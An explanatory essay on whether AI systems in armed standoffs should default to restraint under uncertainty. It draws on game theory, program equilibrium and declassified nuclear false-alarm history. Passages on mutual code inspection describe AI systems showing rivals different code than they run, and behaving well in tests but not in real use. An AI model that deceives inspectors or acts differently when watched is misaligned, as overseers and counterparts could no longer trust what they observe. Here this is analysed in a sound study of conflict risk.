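# Lenient cooperation defaults as a safeguard against accidental conflict between AI systems

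## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A lenient default is a rule that makes an AI system cooperate, or hold back, when it cannot reliably predict what its counterpart will do. It is meant to prevent accidental conflict, which starts when one side wrongly believes that the other is attacking or about to attack. The idea is part of the study of how AI systems with rival owners might deal with one another. This field borrows heavily from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

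Suppose that two states each put an AI system in charge of protecting a satellite network. Either system can disable the other's satellites, and whichever strikes first does most of the damage. To build confidence, the states let each system read the other's code. The first system forecasts a 60% chance that the second will strike within the hour. The forecast is poor because the other program is long, time was short, and the same method has been wrong before on programs of this kind. By striking, the first system risks starting a war with a rival that was going to do nothing, but by waiting, it risks losing satellites that it could have saved.

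This is a standoff, in which each side can gravely harm the other and gains from striking first if the other is about to strike. A system with a lenient default would wait unless it had good grounds to expect an attack. The argument for waiting assumes that predictions sometimes fail, even between systems that can inspect each other, and that a needless fight does far more harm than losing the advantage of striking first.

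The two main objections concern a counterpart that knows the rule. Such a counterpart might exploit it by making itself hard to predict, receiving the cooperation that the rule grants to confusing programs, and attacking anyway. The rule may also weaken deterrence, because an attacker that can count on the benefit of the doubt has less reason to fear retaliation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes a related problem. If decision-makers could use an AI system to preview how an adversary's system would respond, they would miscalculate less often, but they could also stop just short of the point that would trigger retaliation. Some randomness in the responses would keep them from being certain where that point was.

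The case for lenient defaults draws on several literatures that developed separately. Au and Nau, in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, argue that software agents can avoid conflicts only if they distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour. In experiments on repeated games with noise, "lenient" has a settled meaning, and the successful strategies in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* were lenient in that they did not retaliate for a first defection. Work on programs that read each other supplies the idea of mutual inspection, and studies of nuclear warning systems and of deterrence supply much of the rest. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, explains why very capable AI systems might still fight, and suggests building systems that reason more cautiously about commitments, which is similar to a lenient default but not the same. These ideas do not fit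 together perfectly, because a lenient player in a repeated game overlooks a defection that has already happened and can respond to the next one, while a system in a standoff has to decide beforehand and there may be no next round.

### Three games

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story that gave the game its name, two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to stay silent or to confess and let the other take the blame (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Staying silent is cooperating and confessing is defecting. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Mutual cooperation gives each player the reward R, and mutual defection gives each the punishment P. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source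 Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional values, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

With those numbers, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

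Two other orderings of the four payoffs give Stag Hunt and Chicken, which also matter for standoffs. The Stag Hunt numbers below come from the Encyclopedia, and the Chicken numbers come from Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

| Game | T | R | P | S | What "cooperate" means between armed rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Forgo a strike that would pay |
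| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Keep a peace that both prefer, at the risk of keeping it alone |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | −10 | −1 | Back down |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by deserting a partner who hunts stag, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other will. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either expects 2 points from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because a hunter with no idea what the partner will do has reason to defect, while a lenient default would have that hunter cooperate.

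In Chicken, by contrast, serious doubt about whether the other player will cooperate favours cooperating. Two drivers head for each other, and cooperating means swerving. A crash is the worst result for both, so a driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve. With the numbers in the table, going straight is worthwhile only if the probability that the other driver will swerve is above 90%. However, a reputation for swerving also does the most harm in Chicken, because the best reply to a driver who is sure to swerve is to go straight. Clifton points out that both drivers have reason to commit early to going straight by visibly throwing out their steering wheels, and that a driver has less reason to do so if the other cannot see it. Transparency can therefore encourage dangerous commitments as well as prevent them.

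The satellite standoff is either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Each side gains from striking if the other is about to strike, so P is larger than S, which rules out Chicken. If a side would also gain by striking a peaceful rival, the standoff is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A system with a lenient default would then give something up in every encounter, and only repeated dealings or some link between the two sides' choices could make that worthwhile. If neither side would gain that way, the standoff is a Stag Hunt, and fear of being struck is the only reason to strike. The proposal is meant to prevent fights that neither side wanted, and such a fight is mutual defection in a Stag Hunt.

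### Programs that read each other

Mutual inspection links the two sides' choices. In a program game, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different program.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches interactions between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses it with Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. If both players submit this program, the two copies recognise each other and cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, which is impossible when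 players choose their actions directly. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that Howard and McAfee each described such a program, and that Tennenholtz later rediscovered it and analysed it as an equilibrium between the people who choose the code. The program is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

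The identity check is very brittle, though. Oesterheld observes that one extra space in one copy breaks the match, as does rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Two designers who both wanted peace would then get 1 each instead of 3 because of a formatting choice. Since the check defects against every program that isn't an exact copy, it is about as far from a lenient default as a cooperative program can be. It shows how strictness can cause conflict when a program fails to recognize another that was also meant to cooperate.

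### Why inspection leaves doubt

The program could improve on this by running its counterpart's code and responding in kind to what it does, rather than comparing the text of the code. But if both programs do this, the first must run the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever reaches an answer. A program can avoid this regress by occasionally acting without simulating, or by searching for a logical proof of what the other will do instead of simulating it.

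Any real proof search has to stop somewhere. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a fixed number of characters, that its opponent will defect. They test it against an easily predicted opponent, a program that ignores its input and always defects. With a limit of ten characters, the search fails because the proof is too long, and the program cooperates with a defector. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that failing to prove a statement is different from proving its negation. The program learns nothing about its opponent from the failed search but must still do something, and what it does then is its default.

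The difficulty is worse for large AI systems. Oesterheld asks, "What programs can one really prove things about?", and Filan answers that the proofs are best read as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs. Levine (2026) similarly observes in *Math for AI safety* that a proof search either finds a proof or returns nothing, whereas an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. A mathematical theory exists for assigning such probabilities to unproved statements, but it does not ensure that they are right in a particular case an hour before a possible attack.

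Programs and language models can simply read an opponent's code and guess what it will do. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) mentions an early open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which analysis of the opponent was so fragile that the top finishers ignored its code. Oesterheld recalls entries in one such contest that looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and a winner that, he thinks, contained those words and defected anyway. Language models do far better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance. Today's models are much stronger and would presumably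 score higher, but people wrote those strategies to play a simple game, not to mislead a reader.

AI systems that were better at reading each other could still mispredict each other. Clifton suggests that a complex system's willingness to fight may depend on factors that are "difficult to compress". The only way to learn it would then be to run computationally demanding simulations of what the system would do in many hypothetical situations. Clifton adds that it may be hard to verify that the other side has disclosed its real private information.

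A player may run different code from the code it shows. Duclaux and colleagues study this problem as "undetectable deviations", which a player has if it can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players can do this, the stable outcomes (leaving aside players who randomise) are exactly those of the original game without inspection. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing has the same weakness, since a system that can tell a test from the real event can behave well in the test and badly in the real event. Mutual inspection therefore helps only to the extent that each side is guaranteed to see what it will actually face.

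### False alarms and missed attacks

Mispredictions can be false alarms, where the system signals an attack when there is none, or missed attacks, where it fails to recognise a real one. The two have very different consequences, and an accuracy of 88% does not indicate how the remaining 12% divides between them.

For a forecast of given quality, a system must trade false alarms against missed attacks. Suppose it computes a suspicion score and strikes when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold spares more peaceful counterparts but lets more real attackers through. The options range from always striking, which misses no attacks, to never striking, which avoids acting on any false alarm. Reducing both errors requires a better forecast. A lenient default sets a high threshold when the score is a poor guide to whether the counterpart will attack.

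The proof-searching programs show the trade-off most clearly, because each rules out one error completely but remains open to the other. Critch and colleagues prove that the lenient program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, never defects against a cooperator. The strict program, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, never cooperates with a defector. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the two meet, the strict program defects and the lenient one cooperates for every length of search, so the lenient player gets 0 and the strict player gets 5. Critch and colleagues favour the strict rule, partly because two copies of the lenient program defect against each other when their searches are long enough.

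Leniency can also be adjusted between these extremes. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that has only a probability distribution over its possible opponents. It cooperates if the share of them it can prove cooperative reaches a set level, which they call the caution parameter. A low setting makes the program lenient. With such partial information, even the strict design loses its guarantee against exploitation, because the actual opponent may not be among the programs it has proved cooperative.

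Where the dial should stand depends on the stakes, and in the Stag Hunt the calculation is short. Let p be the probability that the counterpart strikes. Holding back earns (1 − p)R + pS on average, and striking earns (1 − p)T + pP. Holding back is better as long as

p < (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

R − T is what a system loses by striking a peaceful counterpart, and P − S is what it loses by waiting when its counterpart strikes. With the payoffs in the table, the limit is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, so a system that believed the 60% forecast should strike. If every outcome in which anyone strikes is reduced by 20 points to represent the damage of a war, R − T rises to 21, P − S stays at 3, and the limit rises to 87.5%, so the system should wait. But if the victim of a first strike loses a further 60 points, P − S becomes 63 and the limit falls back to 25%.

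The premise that a needless fight is far worse than a forgone advantage is therefore too weak on its own. A lenient system that misses an attack loses more than an advantage, because it suffers the first strike, which in some standoffs decides the outcome. Leniency is much safer for a side with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate effectively after absorbing an attack.

The value of p also has to allow for the accuracy of the forecast, which gives the lenient side a strong argument. Suppose that attacks come in one hour out of a thousand, and that the forecast is right 88% of the time both when an attack is coming and when none is. In a thousand hours it will raise about 120 false alarms and, on average, slightly less than one true alarm. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack is then about 0.7%, far below any of the limits above. Officers watching for missiles have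 faced the same problem. But the argument depends on attacks being rare, and the assumed rate describes counterparts who did not know how the system would treat an uncertain alarm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the possibility that growing offensive cyber capabilities, without matching defences, will make coercion between AI systems easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. If so, attacks would become more common and forecasts less accurate.

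## The record of nuclear false alarms

Like the satellite system, officers who watch for incoming missiles can face a choice between acting on an alarm that may be false and waiting. In October 1960, echoes from the moon set off a missile attack warning at a US radar in Greenland, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. American, Soviet and Russian warning systems have since produced many other false alarms, and nobody has ever fired a nuclear weapon in response.

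The danger of a false alarm depends on how a state plans to respond to a warning. A state with a launch-on-warning policy fires back on sensor data alone, before any weapon has landed. A state can instead wait for confirmation, usually a nuclear explosion on its own territory, and retaliate with whatever weapons survive. Waiting is a form of lenient default, though the state still commits to retaliating once it is certain of the attack.

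### Simulated missiles, November 1979

NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, collects data from warning satellites and radars and sends its analysis to other command posts. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

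The missiles were simulated by software for testing NORAD's computers, which had somehow got into the live warning display, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but had been refused for lack of funds.

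Officers could check the display against satellites that look for the heat of rocket engines and radars that track the missiles themselves. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the checks in a report to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers noticed such contradictions within 60 seconds, and a conference of senior officers ruled the attack spurious in less than six minutes.

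Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on how far the alert reached the nuclear forces. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had received orders to raise its alert level. Forden writes only that missile crews received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's report. Kimball probably overstates the alert, because Brown was reporting on forces under his own command, although he also wanted to reassure Carter.

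### A faulty chip, June 1980

Brown assured Carter that new rules on test computers had made a repeat impossible. Seven months later another part of the system failed. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s.

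US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alert and described the main events in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had detected nothing. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

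In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs minute by minute what the displays showed. SAC's screens cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly landed already. Although every command post had by then concluded that the data were false, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would include the president. This set off further precautions, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false reading. A week later, Bartholomew told the secretary of state in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (1980) that the alarm had lasted about three minutes.

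Brzezinski may have come closer to recommending war than any of these officers. Robert Gates, then on the White House staff, later wrote that an assistant woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the story to November 1979. Kimball, drawing on newly declassified documents, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better. The story is second-hand, but it suggests that the false numbers reached senior officials before the sensor readings that contradicted them.

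On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning reappeared. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had dismissed the warning. Hart and Goldwater conclude that the system worked, because people judged the data correctly and took no irrevocable step. Podvig instead concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little, because officers who could see that the sensors showed no attack still gave weight to a screen of random numbers.

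Both readings fit the events, because SAC set different thresholds for different actions. Bombers on the ground could survive a strike only by taking off before it arrived, and starting their engines gained time with little downside. An AI system with a lenient default could likewise protect itself at the first alarm while requiring much better evidence before it struck. But a rival may mistake precautions for preparations to attack. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out, and hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

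### Petrov and Soviet procedure, September 1983

The best-known false alarm happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at the control centre for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, gives the familiar account. The system reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, could find no visual confirmation. By one estimate, there were eight to fifteen minutes for all the checks.

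Petrov reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles from a single base. No radar had confirmed the launches, and he had spent weeks debugging the main computer. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill. The satellites had misidentified reflected sunlight as rocket flames. In Forden and Kimball's version, Petrov refused to pass the alarm to his superiors, and his disobedience prevented a software error from causing a nuclear war.

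Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, disputes much of this. The computer seems to have sent the alarm automatically all the way up the chain to the General Staff, with Petrov's assessment following. The General Staff received alarms fairly regularly. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher commands were ready to treat this one as an attack, and thinks they would probably have recognised the error without Petrov.

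Soviet procedure also put several steps between an alarm and a launch. In peacetime the system could not physically carry a launch order until the national leadership issued a "preliminary command", probably after a conference call between the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leadership could order a launch only after that confirmation, and it could still decline. A Soviet insider told Podvig that the leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident. The worst likely decision that night was therefore a preliminary command, and Podvig concludes that the danger was "somewhat exaggerated".

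The Soviet Union considered and rejected launch on warning in the late 1960s. Its radars could not detect missiles far enough away to give its leaders time to decide. American missiles were also not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so Soviet planners could count on a second strike. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

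Podvig makes a strong case that Petrov did not save the world single-handedly, but a weaker one that the night was fairly safe. He describes the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent, and relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. With so few records, the lack of evidence that the General Staff considered a response is only weak evidence that it did not. A preliminary command would also have removed real safeguards by authorising at least one reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and established that the leadership was lost. The procedure allowed the leaders to wait for explosions but did not require them to, since launch on warning was technically possible.

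Two lesser-known cases support Podvig's view that higher commands could catch errors. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. The warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 another site treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as real. Neither alarm started the retaliation procedure.

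In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed. The others recognised the mistake and ignored the standard procedure, but this suggests they might also ignore a genuine order.

### A rocket from Norway, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar detected it and raised an alarm. It looked to the operators like a Trident missile from an American submarine, perhaps sent to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere before the main attack. Norway had sent Russia a letter about the launch a month earlier. According to Podvig, the notice most likely never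 reached the radar operators.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his Cheget, the briefcase terminal that connects Russia's leaders in a nuclear emergency. On this basis, Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals during the alarm, because no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it. There is some evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after. Even if he used it during the alarm, he could have issued only a preliminary command, and no account reports one. Forden also notes that Russian satellites continuously covered the American missile fields and must have shown that no massive attack was coming. Few official documents are available, so nobody outside Russia knows how long its officers considered the rocket a threat, or whether they ever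 did.

### Why nobody fired

Cross-checks between sensors ended the American alarms. They worked because the faults of 1979 and 1980 were in NORAD's computers and communications, while the satellites and radars reported to the command posts by separate routes. The order in which sensors should detect an attack provided a further check. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, describes a seven-minute conference on an alarm from a radar that would be among the last to detect a real attack. The sensors that should have detected it earlier had reported nothing, so an attack was very unlikely from the start. Readings from similar sensors add little evidence. Chatham House reports that Petrov consulted other satellites in the same network, and they agreed with the false warning.

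Officers also expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis, so they doubted any warning of attack that came without one. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a low starting probability of attack. This protection is weakest in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had come during high political tension or coincided with Soviet missile tests. Such a coincidence was quite possible. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that a Soviet training launch in March 1980 set off a threat assessment conference because the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

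Soviet officers knew their equipment was unreliable, so they tended to treat odd signals as malfunctions. A lenient default relies on the same awareness. Better equipment could therefore produce fewer false alarms but make officers more inclined to believe the ones that remained.

Podvig suggests that the most important protection may have been a posture that did not depend on launching before impact. The Soviet Union could lose most of its missiles and still retaliate, so waiting was much less dangerous than acting on a mistake. Kimball likewise argues that today's American and Russian arsenals are large and varied enough to make launch under attack unnecessary. But posture cannot be the whole explanation, because the American false alarms also ended peacefully, even though American war plans from the late 1970s included an option to launch while an attack was under way.

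Russia's published doctrine has moved the other way. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use when Russia receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that the reasons for waiting have not changed. He expects false alarms to become more dangerous if Russia does adopt launch on warning in practice.

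A case from the same month as Petrov's alarm shows what can happen without these protections. On 1 September 1983 a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace near the path of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Soviet radar operators lost track of the reconnaissance aircraft, then mistook the airliner for it. Bad weather prevented controllers on the ground from identifying the plane. The pilot sent to intercept it reported flashing lights, but this raised no doubts on the ground, and he received the order to fire. All 269 people on board died. Officers did not show the restraint here that they showed over missile warnings. An intruding spy plane was much more plausible than a surprise nuclear attack, and shooting it down did not mean starting a nuclear war.

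### What the record leaves untested

None of these alarms came from a real attack. Ignoring every one would therefore have been correct, and the record contains no evidence on how often cautious officers would miss an attack. The false data had caused confusion, and in 1980 Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that came after a stream of stray signals. An enemy could plant such signals to exploit the officers' readiness to dismiss them.

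No one tested whether a rival would exploit a known policy of waiting. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, which believed that the Soviet build-up of the 1970s was aimed at a first-strike capability. Moscow's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. The Soviet record is evidence that a state can wait without being attacked, but its rival did not know that it would wait, whereas a rival would know this under mutual inspection.

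Few cases are well documented, and secrecy affects which ones are known. The Petrov alarm became public only in the 1990s. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers, although such errors happened occasionally. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the institutions learned from them.

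An all-out nuclear war would also leave few historians to study the record of false alarms, so those able to study it would tend to find no such war, whether the risk had been high or low. Decades without a war are therefore weaker evidence that the system is safe. They are still some evidence, because a single mistaken launch or a limited exchange would have left plenty of people to report it, and neither has happened.

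### How AI systems would differ

An AI system could have far less time than missile officers had to judge whether a warning is real. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the officers of November 1979 needed nearly six minutes to reach a firm judgement. One AI system's attack on another's software could be over in seconds. Machines can compare sensor readings much faster than people can, but some evidence takes time to appear no matter how fast the computer is. The northern warning radars would detect land-based missiles several minutes after satellites had detected the launch. If independent evidence arrives only after the damage, a system gains nothing by waiting for it.

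Copies of one program could also all make the same mistake at once. About thirty separate staffs judged the mistaken alert order, and one got it wrong. If copies of a single program had run all thirty centres, with one chance in thirty that the program would obey such an order, the average number of centres on alert would still be one, but the outcome would be either none or all thirty. Asking a second copy for its opinion would be no better than Petrov's check with the other satellites. If rival states built their systems on the same model, both could misread an event at the same moment, and each side's precautions would seem to confirm the other's fears.

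Mutual inspection might have calmed some Cold War fears, because American officials who read the Soviet launch procedure would have seen that it allowed a launch only after explosions. But the procedure would not have revealed a failing chip, and even owners with full access to their equipment could struggle to explain a failure. Nobody could reproduce the exact failure of November 1979, and Brown told Carter in July 1980 that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests. Podvig adds that an officer who doubts an AI system's assessment may get no help from a higher command centre that does not know how the system reached that assessment.

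More information can also make restraint less likely. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces raised their readiness in response. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert. He later learned how large the Soviet alert had been, and wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" had he known. An AI system that could see every precaution its rival was taking might be less likely to hold back than Perroots was.

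The largest difference may be second-strike capability. Soviet leaders could wait because they expected enough missiles to survive. In the satellite standoff, a system that waits for confirmation may have little left to respond with. The nuclear record therefore supports a lenient default mainly for AI systems with some means of surviving a first strike, such as spare satellites or a backup beyond the rival's reach.

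### Hotlines and incident channels

A government can also resolve doubt about an alarm by asking the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They revised the agreement in 1971 and added a protocol on urgent nuclear messages in 1976. The protocol appears to have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The call in the title came on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, which is very little time to contact a foreign government, let alone decide whether to believe its answer.

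Neither side used the hotline during the Petrov alarm or Able Archer. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, did write to Carter, calling the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States took almost three weeks to respond. Its reply, which a State Department adviser thought "gratuitously snotty", called Brezhnev's message inaccurate and unacceptable.

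Trust is a harder problem than speed. After the Norwegian rocket, the United States proposed a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data. Forden objects that Russia would never believe that the United States would pass on news of its own attack. An attacker and an innocent party would both report that nothing was happening, so the listener would learn almost nothing from the report. Advance notice is more useful, because the recipient can compare it with what its sensors later detect. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up centres that exchange notices of missile launches, among other things, and a 1988 agreement covered launches of ballistic missiles. That agreement did not cover Norway's research rocket. Norway had sent Moscow a letter with the right information, but the letter did no good if the radar operators never saw it.

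In a fact sheet of 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but called them AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

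Neither government's sentence on the channel defines an incident or sets a deadline for replying. A channel between officials could help them explain an event afterwards or warn of a test that another country's systems might misread. It could prevent an accidental strike only if the AI system that raised the alarm could safely wait for people to talk.

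## Estimates of how often a false alarm would lead to war

Whether a system can safely wait depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm each possible mistake would do. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these two factors combine. Researchers have also tried to estimate how often a false alarm would lead to nuclear war, since decades of false missile alarms provide some data.

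### An illustration with invented numbers

Almost all the alarms from the 88% forecast in the satellite example were false, and even a much better detector would give mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of peaceful encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a real attack, then in 100,000 encounters the detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks and gives 999 false alarms in the 99,900 peaceful encounters, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. If one encounter in ten involves an attack, about 92% of its alarms are correct.

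How to act on these figures depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If A is the extra loss from striking an innocent counterpart and B is the extra loss from holding back under real attack, striking has the lower expected loss only when the probability of a real attack is greater than A/(A + B). This is the same threshold as in the Stag Hunt calculation, where A was R − T and B was P − S. If A is 100, the threshold is about 83% when B is 20 and about 5% when B is 2,000.

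| | Survivable first blow (B = 20, threshold 83%) | Disarming first blow (B = 2,000, threshold 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rare (alarm right 9% of the time) | Wait | Strike |
| Crisis (alarm right 92% of the time) | Strike | Strike |

Waiting is the better choice only when attacks are rare and the first blow is survivable. Either a crisis or a disarming first blow is enough to make responding the better choice. The top right cell is the most troubling, because a system that followed the calculation there would start about ten needless wars for every real attack it answered. A better rule for handling alarms would not help much there, but making the first blow survivable would help because it lowers B.

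A second detector can also help, if there is time to consult it. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. If it also signals an attack, the probability of an attack in the rare-attack case rises from 9% to about 91%. If it does not, the probability falls back to one in 1,000. If the second detector is a copy that makes the same mistakes as the first, its agreement would leave the probability at 9%. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), written for the US Defense Department, recommends updating probabilities in this way and stresses that the method must allow for missed warnings as well as false alarms.

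### A model of mistaken launches

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The tree follows the American procedure, and the paper assumes that Russia's is roughly equivalent.

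The procedure has three levels. A report from one kind of sensor leads to a low-level conference of officers. If a second kind of sensor confirms the report, the officers hold a mid-level conference. A convincing enough threat leads to a top-level conference with the president, who can order a launch. In calm periods, a mistaken launch therefore requires a mid-level false alarm, a decision to take it to the president, and an order to fire.

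In a crisis, a false alarm can lead to war in fewer steps, because a low-level alarm that officers cannot explain in time may count as evidence of attack. The model's online *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who explained that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to justify that confidence. NORAD was even prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. In the illustration, entering a crisis corresponds to moving from the upper row of the table to the lower one.

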